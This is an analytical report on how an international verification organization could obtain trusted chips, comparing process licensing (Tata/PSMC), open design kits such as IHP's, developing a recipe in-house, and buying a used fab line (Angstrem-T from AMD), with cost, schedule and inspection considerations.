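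Tata has at most eighteen months between the arrival of its first machines in 2027 and its target of mid-2028. If the first wafer comes out only in 2028, Tata will have six months or less for test chips, reliability tests and improving the yield. Meeting the target then looks possible only if almost everything works the first time, or if "commercial operations" begin before the process has passed all its tests. TSMC needed more than two and a half years to build its first fab in Japan and bring it to volume production, even with its own process and experienced engineers. Even if Tata meets its new date, almost four years will have passed since it completed the agreement, so the organization should plan for at least that long.

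### Training in Taiwan

Tata needs more than 5,000 engineers and technicians for Dholera and its chip packaging plant in Assam. Its young engineers train at Taiwanese fabs for three to six months, according to Financial Express. *Tata Electronics' Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that about 300 recent graduates were at PSMC's fab in September 2026. Trainees at a working fab can learn how a machine behaves when it is running properly, which alarms matter and when to stop a batch of wafers, before Dholera has any machines to practise on.

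In six months, a graduate can follow only about four wafers from start to finish at 90 nm. That is enough time to learn to run a machine, but finding the cause of a fall in yield takes experience of many faults. Tata has therefore also hired experts from 14 or 15 countries. Its supply-chain chief, Srinivas Sathya, said there was still "quite a chasm" between India's engineering talent and what the industry needs.

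The organization's fab would be much smaller. DMEA's foundry had just over a hundred engineers and support specialists, and a donor could train a group of that size more easily than Tata's 300. But each party would want some of its own citizens among the trainees, and the donor would decide whom to admit. If a Taiwanese donor refused Chinese trainees, only one side's engineers would know how to run the fab when it opened. The donor's engineers could teach the others at the new fab, but only after its machines arrived. The organization should agree with the donor on which nationalities it will train before paying for the process.

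### Terms the licence would need

A process licence usually limits the sites where the buyer may use the process, and sometimes the products it may make. The organization could accept tight limits on both, but it would need some rights that an ordinary chipmaker wouldn't. It would have to give sample chips to the parties' laboratories, make deliberately altered ones to test the inspectors, and let outside researchers take chips apart and publish what they find. Process licences often forbid such disclosures. Other companies would also have to give some permissions, because the design kit and cell libraries may contain their work. Tata, for example, brought in Synopsys, a US maker of chip-design software, to help develop its design kits.

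The licence would also need to specify who owns later improvements. A commercial buyer wants the licensor's future improvements, and the licensor often asks for the buyer's in return. The organization would want as few changes as possible, because the parties would have to inspect each one. But suppliers will eventually stop selling some of the chemicals and spare parts, so the organization would need the right to make its own changes to the recipe and to get the licensor's help with them.

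India's state-owned Semi-Conductor Laboratory at Mohali has run the same 180 nm process for more than a decade, under licence from Tower, which later offered its 65 nm process to one of the failed bids. The laboratory makes small numbers of chips, mainly for the country's space programme, including a processor for its rockets. It resembles the organization's fab more than Dholera does, because its public owner runs it for its own needs and doesn't depend on sales. A 180 nm process might be good enough for the simplest verification chip. But the laboratory hasn't developed its own 90 nm or 28 nm process from that experience, and Tata had to get those from PSMC. The organization should therefore license the node it expects to need for the life of the agreement, rather than count on developing the next one itself.

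Losing a process licence is more dangerous for the organization than for a company. Licensors commonly keep the right to end a licence if the buyer breaks its terms, and the buyer must then stop using the process. If the organization lost its licence because one inspector had leaked a document, every party would lose its supply of trusted chips. The contract should instead let the licensor claim damages while the fab keeps running.

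The Indian government can demand its subsidy back with interest if Tata abandons the project, and the fab must stay in commercial production for at least three years, according to the *Guidelines for Modified Scheme for setting up of Semiconductor Fabs in India* (2023) from the electronics ministry, MeitY. But these rules bind only Tata, not PSMC, and a refund to the government would do little for parties that needed the chips.

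The donor fab could also become unavailable during the transfer. In March 2026 PSMC sold its fab at Tongluo, in Taiwan, to the US memory-chip maker Micron for $1.8 billion, and Micron is installing memory production lines there, according to Focus Taiwan's *PSMC, Micron to begin tech collaboration as sale of Miaoli plant completed* (2026). Tata's 2024 announcement described Tongluo as PSMC's new 28 nm fab. It is unclear whether Dholera's processes depend on that fab. The organization could reduce this risk by collecting the full recipe, sample wafers and test results when it signs the contract, instead of piece by piece.

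The licensor's government must also permit the transfer. Taiwan's strictest list of protected chip technologies covers processes at 14 nm and below, so it excludes PSMC's 28 nm process, though other export rules may apply. Indian officials met Taiwanese officials and PSMC in June 2024 but mainly offered assurances about India's import rules and customs duties, according to The Indian Express (2024).

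An organization with China among its members would find it much harder to license a process from Taiwan, which tightly restricts the transfer of chip technology to China. The organization would also want the licensor's government to promise in a treaty not to withdraw its approval later. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would be very unlikely to sign a treaty with Taiwan's government. India has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan either, but an Indian company could still sign a contract with a Taiwanese one. The organization would probably have to look for a licensor outside Taiwan, despite PSMC's experience of selling its processes abroad.

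### Trade secrets and inspectors

India's subsidy rules show that an ordinary government can monitor a fab it subsidises without seeing any process settings. Before Tata can receive its second payment, it must report its progress on the building, the machines and the technology transfer. Officials can visit to check its claims, but must give notice. They want to know whether the machines exist and the invoices are genuine.

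The parties would want their inspectors to read those settings. But a licence normally lets only the buyer's own staff see the recipe, and only the parts they need for their work. The licensor would find it hard to make an exception for inspectors who worked for governments with chip companies of their own. The organization would have to show the inspectors enough for the parties to accept the chips, without giving the licensor grounds to end the licence. Uranium-enrichment companies such as Urenco have long had to satisfy inspectors without revealing their technology, so the conflict may be resolvable.

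It also becomes smaller if the parties separate the masks from the machine settings. Most settings affect the whole wafer. An etching machine that runs two seconds too long over-etches every chip, and it can't add a few transistors to one corner of the circuit. A saboteur who wants to add a hidden circuit normally has to change a mask. The parties therefore have a strong case for seeing the masks and the rules for checking them, and a weaker one for seeing every temperature and gas flow.

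The settings still matter, because a small change could make the random-number generator slightly predictable, or stop a sensor from detecting a voltage glitch, while the rest of the chip worked normally. But inspectors could look for such effects without knowing the recipe. Fabs usually print small test structures between the chips on a wafer, and the design kit specifies how the transistors should behave. The parties could measure the test structures themselves and reject any wafer whose measurements fell outside the permitted range. They could also test the random-number generators and glitch sensors directly on a sample of chips.

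A party might still suspect that the licensor had built a weakness into the recipe before it was frozen. The organization could partly address this by choosing a version that the licensor already uses for ordinary customers. A weakness in the shared recipe should also appear in those customers' chips, and any party could buy some and test them in its own laboratory.

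## Germany's IHP and its open process design kit

Since 2020 a few fabs have published their process design kits, the files that describe what a process can make. Anyone can download them without paying a fee or signing a confidentiality agreement. The Leibniz Institute for High Performance Microelectronics (IHP) in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, has published a kit for its 130 nm process and led a project to make a security chip with open design tools. This makes it a good case for testing whether published kits offer a way to avoid the licences that DMEA and Tata needed.

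IHP is a public research institute with its own fab. *Integrated Circuits design using open-source EDA tools and open-source PDK's* (Herman, 2025) describes a pilot line for 200 mm wafers that runs around the clock, making prototypes and filling small production orders. The institute has more than 350 employees of over 40 nationalities. It specialises in BiCMOS, which adds very fast bipolar transistors for radio circuits to the ordinary transistors (CMOS) of a digital chip. A verification chip could do without the bipolar transistors, and IHP also offers a plain CMOS version of the process.

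### What a design kit leaves out

*Fabless Quantum Chip Design and Commercial Production* (2026) lists the usual contents of a process design kit. Design rules set limits such as the minimum width of a metal line. Device models predict how much current a transistor will carry. Layer definitions name the layers a designer can draw on, and cell libraries supply small ready-made circuits that software can arrange by the thousand. The kit also supports the checks a layout must pass before manufacture.

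*From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) calls the kit a "contract" between the designer and the fab. In effect, the fab promises that a layout that follows the rules will behave as the models predict, but it doesn't explain how it achieves this. Some kits give detailed measurements, such as the thickness of each layer and the etch bias, which is the difference between a line's width in the layout and its width after etching. These measurements describe the result of a process step, not how to carry it out.

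A transistor's gate is a narrow strip of etched silicon that switches the transistor on and off. A 130 nm kit might require the strip to be at least 0.13 µm wide and at least 0.18 µm from the next one. These rules and the transistor model are enough for a designer to draw the gate and predict how it will behave.

The process engineer has to make the strip from a film of silicon perhaps 180 nm thick, on an insulating layer only about 2 nm thick. He etches it with a plasma, an electrically charged gas, usually in three stages. A short burst removes the oxide that forms on silicon in air. The main etch cuts straight down through most of the film, and a gentler etch removes the rest without breaking through the insulator. Each stage needs its own gas flows, chamber pressure, power settings, wafer temperature and rule for when to stop. The engineer also has to know how the results drift as residue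 builds up on the chamber walls, and how many wafers he can etch before cleaning the chamber.

If the main etch is 5% slower in some parts of the wafer than in others, about 9 nm of silicon remains in the slow areas when the fast ones are clear. If the last stage etches silicon 100 times faster than the insulator, clearing that 9 nm takes only 0.09 nm of insulator off the fast areas. If it etches silicon only 5 times faster, they lose 1.8 nm, nearly the whole layer. The design rule is the same in both cases, so someone who had only the kit would have to find the right settings by experiment, then do the same for the other steps.

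A kit can even be written for a process that no fab runs. Edwards's *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* mentions FreePDK45, a university kit with no connection to any particular fab, which students can use to design chips that nobody can make.

An open kit could make a process licence easier to negotiate, though it can't replace one. If the licensor had already published its kit, all the parties could read it before the talks began. With an ordinary kit, the organization would need several firms' permission to show the parties the files.

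### A security chip made with open tools

In March 2021 IHP and its partners began a project called HEP, or VE-HEP, with money from the German research ministry, according to the science news service idw. They wanted to make a hardware security module, a chip that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. The project was aimed mainly at the car industry, but a verification chip would perform many of the same functions as this module.

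The project used open design software because a designer has to trust the software as well as the fab. Chip-design software converts code describing a circuit into a layout. Heyszl, Sigl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Electronics* that the software could insert a backdoor during this conversion or remove a security feature as redundant. They think hardware Trojans are mainly a concern in the early stages of design, and they knew of no reported case of altered mask data. But they also cite research showing that changes to a few transistors in a random-number generator can defeat all of a device's encryption.

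*Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, by Henkes, Reith and colleagues, describes the chips. The processor follows RISC-V, an instruction set that is free to use. The design also includes circuits for AES, a standard encryption method, and for the large-number arithmetic in digital signatures. The first chip measured 11.5 mm² and the second 13.7 mm², and memory took up 10.2 mm² of each. The team had working chips after about a year and a half. Because of a bug in the software, they switched off a function that chooses the best cell sizes and settled for a slow 25 MHz.

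The second chip measures 13.7 mm², a little over half the 25 mm² assumed earlier for the verification chip. That leaves about 11 mm² for everything the HEP chip lacked, so the assumption looks reasonable for a simple verification chip at 130 nm.

The team simulated the design and ran it on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire with software, before sending it to the fab. They also used formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a circuit meets its specification, and found several bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. To see how many errors such proofs would catch, they developed a way to plant errors in a design. The protected AES circuit was too complex to verify in one piece, so they split it into steps and verified each separately.

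The second chip protects its AES keys by masking, which splits each secret value into random parts so that the chip's power use doesn't reveal it. The team tested the masked circuit for leaks on an FPGA and planned to repeat the test on the finished chips. The second test matters because the same circuit can leak differently in a different physical layout.

Several parts of the work stayed closed. No European open kit existed when the project began, so the first two chips used IHP's proprietary kit. The team needed commercial software to check the layout against the design rules and the intended circuit. IHP also used its own closed software to add metal filler, small pieces of metal in the empty areas that help keep the wafer flat during polishing. Adding filler this way would be awkward for the parties, because the fab changes the layout after the designers have finished it. The organization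 would have to publish the filled layout and let inspectors confirm that the filler was harmless.

The third chip, from late 2023, came closer to the project's goal. The team's public design files, *Open-source, RISC-V-based Hardware Security Module*, show that it used IHP's open kit. OpenROAD, which makes the design software, reports in *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* that the third chip had the same circuit description as the second, that the first two chips worked, and that the team was still testing the third. The evidence of working chips therefore comes from the closed kit, though the open one derives from it.

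None of the three could serve as a verification chip. The first two lacked permanent memory and a trustworthy random-number generator because Henkes and colleagues found no suitable open components, and the third used the same circuit as the second. A verification chip needs permanent memory to keep its secret key when the power is off. It also needs random numbers to create keys and a steady supply of them for masking, so a poor generator would weaken the chip's protection against leaks. IHP (2025) lists a follow-up project to develop permanent memory. The team also wants to add a random-number generator, according to OpenROAD.

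The HEP researchers also found a conflict between testing and security. Chipmakers often add a scan chain, which connects a chip's internal registers in a line so that a tester can load and read them quickly. An attacker can use the same connection to extract keys. Chipmakers can permanently disable it after testing, but they seldom do because they could no longer use it to diagnose faults. Even disabling it may not be enough. The researchers showed on another IHP chip and an Intel FPGA that someone with optical equipment could still locate and read the registers. The parties will want every verification chip thoroughly tested, so they will probably have to accept a scan chain and rely more on the secure enclosure to keep attackers away from the silicon.

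If the remaining closed steps had open replacements, each party could run the same software on the same code and check that it got the same layout. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) similarly says that third parties could check a design step by step if anyone could reproduce it without proprietary tools or components. It also says that commercial design tools still clearly outperform open ones. The parties could probably accept the worse performance for a small chip that runs at a modest speed.

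### Four open kits

SkyWater, a foundry in Minnesota, and Google published the first fully open kit in July 2020, after almost a year of negotiations. GlobalFoundries and Google followed in 2022, IHP in 2023 and the Chinese foundry ICsprout in 2025. Edwards, who worked for a company that supported the SkyWater release, argues that a foundry gains little from keeping the description of an old process secret. Competitors with similar machines could work out much of it, and secrecy leaves the foundry managing confidentiality agreements and answering every customer's questions.

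| Process | Owner | Licence for the kit | Published | Available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWater 130 nm | SkyWater (US), bought by IonQ in July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Design rules, device models, cells, special rules for memory | Yes, until at least May |
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm | GlobalFoundries (US) | Apache 2.0 | Design rules, device models, cells, memory blocks | Yes |
| IHP 130 nm | IHP (Germany), a public institute | Apache 2.0 | Design rules, device models, cells, memory blocks | Yes, in small numbers |
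| ICsprout 55 nm | ICsprout (China), founded by Zhejiang province and Zhejiang University | Apache 2.0 | Design rules, device models, cells | Small test batches only |

Apache 2.0 lets people use and change the files, even in commercial products, as long as they keep the copyright notices. It doesn't oblige the foundry to make anyone's chips. ICsprout uses this licence for its kit but forbids commercial mass production with it because testing isn't finished. A 2024 version of IHP's *130nm BiCMOS Open Source PDK* also carried a warning that the kit was only a preview and not intended for production.

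The SkyWater process was still in use in May 2026, when Tiny Tapeout (2026), a project that puts many small designs on one chip, submitted a batch for manufacture. SkyWater's schedule lists 130 nm shared runs, in which several customers split the cost of the masks and wafers, for January and April 2026 but none later in the year. Its 90 nm runs continue until December. IonQ, the quantum-computer company that now owns SkyWater, says the foundry will keep serving its existing customers. But IonQ bought the foundry to make quantum hardware, so an old 130 nm process may not stay a priority.

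GlobalFoundries agreed to make chips for forty universities with its open kit, according to Synopsys (2025), the design-software company that jointly runs the programme. wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 2* (2026) offered places on another shared run to anyone willing to pay. *Democratizing Silicon* (Benini, 2026) describes the process as a high-voltage technology with 500 nm transistors, so it is less dense than its name suggests, and a verification chip might have to be much larger than at 130 nm.

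In March 2026, IHP was still explaining how to submit open designs (IHP, 2026). Its paid runs take about six months for plain CMOS and eight for BiCMOS, and the basic order is 20 chips, according to *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025). Germany paid for some free runs, but the funding terms forbade selling the chips. Tiny Tapeout could only lend them, for up to two years, to people in the EU and Switzerland (Tiny Tapeout, 2025). If an institute like IHP made verification chips with national research money, the organization would first have to confirm that it could send them to every party.

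ICsprout's kit is the newest and the densest. In April 2026 Benini thought practical designs were still some way off, but by August *ECOS Studio* (Wang, 2026) had reported a RISC-V chip made on the process and running at 100 MHz. Wang's institute helped release the kit, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. ICsprout says it wanted to protect local users from overseas policies on access to open manufacturing. China and the United States now both have open kits, but each kit depends on a foundry in its own country.

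There is no open kit at 28 nm, the oldest node worth considering for a verification chip that redoes some of the AI chip's work. That version's 1.1 billion transistors would cover very roughly 350 mm² at 55 nm, about four times their area at 28 nm. Under the yield model used earlier, about half of the chips would work at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, but only about 3% would work at 1 defect per square centimetre, the figure assumed for a new fab. Benini says an open kit between 65 nm and 28 nm would be a "game changer". More than 300 people have signed an open letter to draw attention to the problem.

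### When Efabless closed

Most users of SkyWater's open kit dealt with SkyWater through Efabless, a Californian company that combined many customers' designs on shared wafers. It had worked with 50 academic institutions and manufactured 80 commercial designs, according to *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*. Efabless closed without warning in early 2025 when an expected funding round fell through.

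Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reported that one batch of its chips was waiting for packaging and another was still in SkyWater's fab. A new company, ChipFoundry, later acquired the first batch, and Tiny Tapeout had received 200 of the chips by late September. By then Tiny Tapeout no longer expected the second batch to be finished and had cancelled a third. The kit was still free to download, but users could no longer get chips at the old price. Tiny Tapeout estimated that it would need about 50 times its usual volume to match that price by itself.

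Others filled much of the gap within months. Two people from Efabless started ChipFoundry, which offered a SkyWater run in September 2025 on condition that customers filled at least half the places, according to Tiny Tapeout. Tim Ansell, who had started Google's free manufacturing programme, set up wafer.space in Singapore to provide access to GlobalFoundries. It charged $7,000 for 1,000 chips, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*. Both ventures could start quickly partly because the design kits were public and customers already had designs based on them.

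The organization would order whole wafers, so it wouldn't need a company to combine its design with other people's. It would still depend on the foundry that owned the process, and a foundry is harder to replace than an intermediary like Efabless. When Tiny Tapeout moved its stranded designs to IHP, it could take only the digital ones. Software can convert the code for a digital circuit into a layout for a different process, but engineers usually have to redesign analogue circuits by hand. A verification chip's glitch sensors, clock and random-number generator are likely to be at least partly analogue. If the organization lost access to one process, it would have to redesign and retest the parts of the chip that its security most depends on.

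### Developing a recipe without a licensor

The organization could instead develop and publish its own recipe. Inspectors could then read every machine setting without exposing anyone's trade secrets, and no licensor could withdraw permission. LibreSilicon, a group of open-hardware developers, similarly aims to publish a complete manufacturing process as well as a design kit. Its early work was on features about 1 µm wide, far larger than those of a 130 nm process, so it gives little indication of how hard the organization's task would be.

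If an etching step has six important settings and an engineer wants to try three values of each, there are 3⁶, or 729, combinations. A well-chosen set of 18 wafers can show the separate effect of each setting, though it may miss cases where two settings interact. If 100 distinct steps in the process each need such a set, the experiments will use roughly 1,800 wafers.

The engineers would then have to make the steps work together. Suppose they need 20 rounds of complete wafers, with one lot of 25 per round and six weeks for each. That comes to 500 wafers and about 2.3 years if the rounds run one after another. Starting some rounds early would save time, but reliability tests would add several months. Three years is therefore a plausible guess, and the total of 2,300 wafers is less than half of the illustrative order for five million chips. A team with little experience could easily need more.

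IHP is probably the best available comparison for staffing. It develops and runs processes of this kind with a few hundred employees, many of whom work on circuits or materials. If the organization needed 150 engineers for three years, at $150,000 each a year, it would pay them $67.5 million, less than half of the $150 million that VSMC agreed to pay for TSMC's processes. But if they did the work in the organization's own fab, three years of upkeep would add $177 million, at the earlier guess of $59 million a year. Developing a recipe would then cost more than licensing one, and the parties would wait years longer for their chips.

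Doing the work at an institute that already has a fab would make more sense. Engineers from all the parties could take part, so no party would have to rely on another's account of how the process worked. The organization would still have to transfer the recipe to its own fab afterwards. It would also lose a safeguard, because a new process has no ordinary customers whose chips the parties could buy and test for hidden weaknesses.

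A better option may be to ask IHP to sell the right to publish the recipe for its existing CMOS process. IHP specialises in bipolar transistors, which a verification chip doesn't need, so it could keep the steps for making them secret. IHP already has a working fab, and other people have designed chips for the process. It might refuse if the recipe contained suppliers' confidential information, and Germany would have to approve the export of anything its law controls. China and Russia might distrust a process from a NATO country, but they could inspect all of it, which commercial licensors are unlikely to allow.

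Patents are a smaller obstacle than they once were. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so the patents filed by the time 130 nm chips entered mass production have mostly expired. The equivalent patents for 28 nm will mostly have expired by about 2031. Companies kept patenting improvements after production began, and those patents expire later. The organization would need to search for live patents in the country where it planned to build the fab, and could ask that country's government for legal protection against infringement claims.

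Anyone can use an expired patent, but it rarely contains a working recipe. It might give a range of pressures for an etching step, but an engineer needs the specific pressure that suits the machine and the steps before and after it. Companies usually keep those details as trade secrets, which don't expire. The organization could legally find the same settings through its own experiments, but it could be sued if an engineer brought them from a former employer. It should therefore record how its engineers arrived at each setting. The record would also help the parties' inspectors spot a setting that someone had changed without a good reason.

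## Angstrem-T, a Russian fab equipped second-hand

Angstrem-T was a Russian company that set out in the 2000s to build a foundry in Zelenograd, a centre of the country's chip industry on the edge of Moscow. It bought a 130 nm process from the US chipmaker AMD, along with the machines AMD had been running it on in Dresden, Germany, but went bankrupt without coming near its planned output. A similar deal might appeal to the organization, because a buyer who gets a process together with its original machines should avoid much of the matching work that Tata faces at Dholera.

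### A complete line from Dresden

AMD had a whole line to sell because it was switching its Fab 30 from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, a plan it announced in May 2006, according to DW's *US Chipmaker to Invest $2.5 Billion in Dresden Factory* (2006). Angstrem-T's annual report for 2008 dates the process licence to 22 December 2006 and the equipment contract to 20 December 2007. On 9 April 2008 the Russian state development bank, now called VEB.RF, agreed to lend the company up to €815 million. About half, €410.4 million, was for machines, process licences, transport and storage. The rest was €248 million for the building and its utilities, €108.6 million for installation and start-up, and €48 million for working capital.

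How much AMD received is less certain. Experts quoted in the Russian press expected a price of $250 million to $300 million, according to Computerwoche's *AMD to sell old equipment to Russia company*. DV Hardware's *AMD sells Fab 30 200mm equipment to Russia* relayed a German newspaper's report that the sale brought AMD about €132 million in the second quarter of 2008. That figure may leave out payments in other quarters. The loan agreement names Runica Investments, a Cypriot company that owned Angstrem-T, as the machines' supplier, so Angstrem-T may not have paid the price AMD received.

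AMD handed over the documentation for the process in 2008. Angstrem-T's engineers read it on a closed computer system in a restricted area, found that some documents were missing, and got them from AMD. Senior process engineers also trained at Fab 30. The organization should check for missing documents early, while the seller still employs people who know what the files should contain.

The licence covered a process for fast digital circuits but not permanent memory, which Angstrem-T planned to license separately. The organization would also have to add permanent memory if it bought a line that had made computer processors.

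AMD emptied Fab 30 in 2008, before construction began on Angstrem-T's main building. Most of the machines went to a climate-controlled warehouse in the Netherlands. The most delicate ones, such as the lithography scanners, stayed in AMD's cleanrooms in gas-purged packaging. Angstrem-T planned to bring more than 300 machines to Zelenograd in 2010. It is unclear when they arrived, but any that came shortly before production began would have been in storage for about eight years.

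### Seven years late

When AMD sold the line, Angstrem-T expected to start production in autumn 2009. A year later it was aiming for 2011. It made its first chips in 2016, at an opening attended by Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian High Tech Project Struggles after U.S. Sanctions*. The article carries a Reuters interview with the company's chairman, Leonid Reiman. The United States imposed sanctions on the company about a month after the opening. BlackSeaNews' *JSC ANGSTREM-T*, an entry in a sanctions database, dates the US export restrictions to 7 September 2016.

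In 2008 the company planned for output worth 9 to 11 billion roubles a year, but its revenue in one year, probably 2017, was only 101 million roubles (about $1.5 million). By early 2019 all its shares had passed to VEB, and bankruptcy proceedings opened on 4 November.

It is unclear how much of the plant ever ran. *Sber is preparing to buy the Zelenograd chipmaker NM-Tech* (Sorokina-Koroleva, 2026) says that the line from AMD was still not in operation in October 2022. The two accounts could both be right if only some of the machines were running at the 2016 opening, or if the plant stopped during the bankruptcy and had not been restarted.

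### How far sanctions were to blame

Reiman told Reuters that Angstrem-T's failure to repay its loan was partly due to the 2016 sanctions and US restrictions on technology with military uses. He said these had pushed back the project's deadlines, even though the US State Department had approved the original transfer. At the time of the interview, the factory was working, but it could no longer do business with US firms and "the question of procurement" remained.

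The restrictions may explain some of the later delay, but not the earlier years of it. They followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, when the plant was already more than two years behind its 2011 target.

The debt had also grown too large for the business. It stood at 87.4 billion roubles when revenue was 101 million. Even with its planned sales of about 10 billion roubles a year and no costs, Angstrem-T would have needed almost nine years to pay this off. It had borrowed in euros, and the rouble fell. In 2008, before the company had a factory to generate revenue, exchange-rate losses made up half of its costs and interest another third.

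The company's expectations of finding customers also look optimistic. It planned to export up to 70% of its output. The annual report forecasts sales of 9 to 11 billion roubles a year in one part and $800 million to $900 million in another, roughly three times as much at the exchange rate of the time. A source in the Russian industry told Reuters that the market for 90 nm and 130 nm chips had shrunk, and that delays and sanctions had left Angstrem-T's products outdated.

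Sanctions therefore probably didn't cause the failure, but they made a recovery much less likely. They cut the plant off from US suppliers just as it needed help to raise its output, and they must have put off foreign customers as well. The effect of the machines' age is harder to assess. Old machines need more parts and service, so losing suppliers would have hurt the plant more than it would a new fab, but the press accounts don't say how many machines stood idle because they lacked a part.

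The annual report's chapter on risks had mentioned political instability abroad. It said that Angstrem-T could switch to suppliers in other countries within a reasonable time if necessary. It also said that the equipment had no Russian equivalent.

### What became of the plant

A VEB subsidiary called NM-Tech bought the plant out of bankruptcy between 2020 and 2022, according to CNews' *Russian microelectronics company pledges chipmaking machines* (2026). www1.ru (2025) gives the price as one rouble, in settlement of the debt. NM-Tech then had to spend heavily, even before production started. A headline in CNews' archive on the company says that in October 2022 it owed 250 million roubles for argon, oxygen and electricity. In August 2023 VEB opened a new credit line for it of up to 116.4 billion roubles, about $1.6 billion at the exchange rate of May 2026.

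NM-Tech now offers customers 250 nm and 130 nm processes and is still developing a 90 nm one. It hopes to reach full capacity in 2028, according to CNews' *Mysterious Russian chipmaker to bring a large plant to full capacity in 2028* (2026). That would be twenty years after AMD took the line apart. In 2024 NM-Tech had revenue of 649 million roubles and lost 1.2 billion. In spring 2026 Sberbank, a possible buyer, valued it at about 20 billion roubles while VEB wanted 160 billion, according to Kommersant's *NM-Tech may join the United Microelectronics Company by the end of the year* (2026). Even between a buyer and a seller, an eightfold gap suggests that nobody knows what a half-started fab is worth. The plant has since passed to a group that Sberbank controls, according to unnamed sources in Vedomosti's *NM-Tech may have come under the control of the United Microelectronics Company* (2026).

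NM-Tech has one advantage over its predecessor. Sanctions have made imported chips harder to buy, so the plant may at last have customers. One of CNews' experts estimates that Russia could use about 30,000 wafers a month at 90 nm and older nodes, while its fabs process about 8,000.

Angstrem, a separate and older company next door, had guaranteed Angstrem-T's loan, and the debt remained after Angstrem-T failed. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026) reports that Angstrem makes chips for the Russian military and that a court has approved an 18-month rescue plan for it. In January 2026 an appeal court restored VEB's €1.2 billion claim against Angstrem, reversing an earlier ruling that had freed Angstrem from it, according to www1.ru's *1.2 Billion Euros Recovered from Russian Strategic Microchip Plant* (2026). The organization's members would be wiser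 to pay for the fab with direct contributions than to guarantee a loan that the fab may never earn enough to repay.

### The market for used machines

Used 200 mm machines come mainly from chipmakers that close a fab or, like AMD, convert it to larger wafers. Some sell directly to another chipmaker, while others sell to dealers, who often resell the machines one at a time, breaking up the matched set. Manufacturers such as ASML and Applied Materials also refurbish and sell their own old models. They usually charge more than a dealer, but the buyer knows the manufacturer is willing to support the machine. Many chipmakers moved to 300 mm wafers in the 2000s, so a complete 200 mm line is probably harder to find today than it was for Angstrem-T.

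Refurbishment can range from a thorough clean to a complete rebuild. Technicians first remove toxic residues from the chambers and pipes. They replace seals, valves and worn robot parts, overhaul the pumps, repair the electronics and recalibrate the instruments. They then run test wafers and compare the results with the manufacturer's original specification. The buyer should attend this test and repeat it after delivery, because a machine can easily go out of alignment in transit.

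Dealers tend to quote prices privately, so the old AMD sale is still a useful guide. If €132 million paid for 300 machines, the average price was €440,000. If the organization needed 100 machines for a small line, they would cost €44 million at that average, before inflation, refurbishment and shipping. This estimate is very rough, because lithography machines cost far more than the average and the €132 million may not have been the full price. The purchase price is a small part of the total cost. The €132 million would have been only 16% of the €815 million that Angstrem-T could borrow, and even that loan wasn't enough.

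### Who owns the software

Each machine's new owner needs a licence for the software on its control computer, but manufacturers commonly license it only to the original buyer. The new owner then has to request a new licence, pay a fee, and perhaps let the manufacturer inspect the machine first. Some functions may work only with a password or electronic key from the manufacturer. The seller will normally erase its own recipes before shipping, and if it erases too much, the buyer may need the manufacturer to restore the machine.

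The contract and the country's law determine whether a seller can pass on the software without the manufacturer's consent. A buyer who won in court would still need the manufacturer for updates and fault codes. AMD could license its process to Angstrem-T, but it couldn't make promises for the machines' manufacturers. The organization should get written consent from each manufacturer before it pays the seller.

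The parties would also worry that a previous owner or a dealer might have altered the software on used control computers. The organization could wipe every disk and reinstall the software from copies signed by the manufacturer, while the parties' inspectors watched. Many old machines run operating systems that no longer get security updates, so the organization should also keep them off any outside network.

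### Running out of parts

A fab can still buy seals and quartz parts for an old machine from several suppliers. Circuit boards, motors, sensors and lasers are harder to get, because the machine's maker bought many of their components from other companies that stopped producing them years ago. Owners then buy old machines and strip them for parts, which leaves fewer machines for the next buyer.

The organization could buy extra machines at the start for the same purpose. If a part fails at random, and the fab expects to need λ replacements over its lifetime, the chance that n spares will be enough is

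P = e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λⁿ/n!)

If the fab runs two machines of one model for 15 years, and a certain circuit board fails on average once in every ten years of running, the fab should expect to need three replacements. The probability P that six spares will be enough is about 0.966, so the risk of running out is about 3%. But if the model contains 50 different parts that nobody makes any more, each as reliable as the board and with six spares, the chance of running out of at least one is 1 − 0.966⁵⁰, or about 82%. Ten spares of each would reduce that to about 1.5%.

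The calculation overstates the protection the stockpile gives, because some parts decay on the shelf and parts of the same age tend to fail at around the same time, but a good workshop can repair many boards. The calculation still suggests that the organization should buy far more spares than it expects to use while they are still on sale.

A complete commercial line could supply its own spare parts. AMD's machines could process at least 15,000 wafers a month, and the illustrative order needs only about 450, so the organization could run one or two machines of each type and keep the rest for parts. It would have no such reserve for types with only one or two machines in the line.

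### Buying the whole line at once

Angstrem-T knew its machines could run its recipe because they had already run it in Dresden. That could save the organization months of development, though engineers would still have to reconnect and adjust every machine and retest the whole process.

They would have to do so without a donor fab. Tata can compare its wafers with those that PSMC is still making, whereas AMD had dismantled the only line with those exact machines. The organization should therefore ask the seller to run a last set of wafers before switching anything off. The organization would need finished wafers, partly finished ones from many points in the process, and the measurements from each machine. It should also try to hire some of the seller's engineers, who may be looking for work if their fab is closing.

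The seller's timetable is another difficulty. In 2008 AMD wanted its building back, so Angstrem-T had to take the machines before it had anywhere to put them. The organization could avoid this by finishing its building first, but there might then be no suitable line for sale. Alternatively, it could buy a working fab and run it where it stands. The machines would stay in adjustment and many of the staff might stay too, but all the parties would have to accept the country the fab is in.

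None of these arrangements guarantees later service. The machines NM-Tech has pledged to its lender include lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, photoresist equipment from Tokyo Electron in Japan, and etching and metal-deposition machines from Applied Materials in the United States, according to CNews' *Mysterious Russian plant re-pledges its chipmaking equipment* (2026). Angstrem-T's original plan relied on the manufacturers' technicians to start up its machines and on foreign support for the life of the project. The US and EU approvals of 2008 let the line leave Dresden, but they didn't oblige anyone to keep sending parts and technicians. The organization would need permission lasting as long as the machines, which even Samsung and SK Hynix have struggled to get from the United States for their fabs in China.

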